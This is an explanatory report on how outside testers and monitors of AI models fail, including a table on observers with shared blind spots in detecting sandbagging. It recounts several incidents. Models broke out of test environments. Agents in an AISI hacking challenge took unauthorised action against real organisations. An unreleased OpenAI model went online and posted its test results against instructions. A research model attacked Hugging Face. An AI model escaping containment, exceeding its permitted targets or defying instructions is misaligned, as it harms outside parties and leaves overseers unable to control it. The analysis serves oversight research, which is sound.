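Outside observers, like a lab's own checks for sandbagging, add most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three observers misses 30% of threshold crossings. If their errors are independent, all three miss 2.7% of crossings (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose that none of them can detect a tenth of crossings, perhaps because they all use the same type of test harness, and that their other errors are independent. If each observer still misses 30% overall, it misses about 22% of the remaining crossings, and all three together miss about 11% of all crossings.

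| Number of observers | All miss it, independent errors | All miss it, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% |

If three observers share a blind spot, adding two more who also share it barely helps. Adding one who works differently, such as by reading records of internal use instead of running tests, could help much more.

Few firms do outside testing, and their work overlaps. In the TechRadar opinion article *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, the chief technology officer of the IT company Advania UK argues that three of the four known breakouts from test environments in the summer of 2026 trace back to the testing firm Irregular, which made the same kind of mistake in setting up each environment. He concludes that the whole AI industry relies on a few overstretched outside testers.

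These were failures to contain a model, and no public evidence shows that Irregular misjudged what any model could do. Still, OpenAI had relied on Irregular's tests when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex and Sol, and Irregular also tested Astra. AISI has worked with Irregular on how much computing to allow in cyber tests. If one of these groups uses a flawed method, its partners may adopt it too.

An outside tester can create some of the danger it is meant to measure, and AISI has done so. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol. According to OpenAI, AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools, but had meant them to attack only the simulated networks. AISI contained the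 incident within about an hour of discovering it and then published an account.

### Models that stay inside

Staged release has no effect on a model that a company never releases. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack had no early customers whose experience could have corrected OpenAI's view of it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test before launch would not have helped either, because outsiders usually receive the final version of a model and the attack arose much earlier in development.

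Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use. A tester who receives only the model cannot check those procedures.

Holding a model back from the public can lengthen the risky period, because the lab's own staff may keep using it, sometimes in versions without the usual refusals. Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plan to release, could remain in internal use indefinitely. Labs also use such models to write code for their successors, so an unrecognised ability in one model could affect later ones before any customer sees it.

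A lab can apply the idea of staged release to its internal use of a model. Transformer describes another unreleased OpenAI model that got onto the internet and publicly posted its test results, despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, improved the safeguards and then restored it. But the company did not disclose the episode until at least ten weeks after it happened, so outsiders could not assess it at the time.

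The newer arrangements cover models before release better than the old ones did. METR can study Anthropic's internal models, and OpenAI's assessors will see models in training. Pachocki's proposed common limits, based on log-perplexity, would also apply whether or not a lab planned to release the model. But the embedded teams started work after the summer's incidents, and their access covers only part of what the labs do.

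### If everyone misses it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a reason to worry less about a lab recognising a dangerous capability late. According to a summary by daily.dev, they hold that AI's effects depend more on deployment and the obstacles to adoption than on what models can do. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, says their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) groups AI with electricity, the car and the internet. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a capability from the products built on it and from their spread through society, and stresses the wide gap between models and products.

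In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of a model, and compared making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They subtitled their May 2025 essay on AGI "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". They have kept to this position in 2026. In May they questioned whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, and in August they argued from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

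If they are right, a lab that recognises three months late that a model has crossed a threshold may do little harm by the delay, because attackers need time to turn an ability into working operations and defenders can use that time. The Zero Energy result offers some support for this. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautions that the result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team.

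But adoption can be much faster for an attacker than for a hospital or a bank. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, and an attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Defences may spread more slowly. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and advised organisations to deal with flaws in hours rather than days. He also acknowledged that none of his advice was new, so many organisations had already had years to follow it.

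The argument that slow adoption delays harm is much weaker for a single successful attack than for harms that need many people to adopt a product. The research model that broke into Hugging Face had no customers and was not part of a product, so slow adoption could not have delayed the harm. Better defences, starting with securing the exposed credentials, might have limited it.
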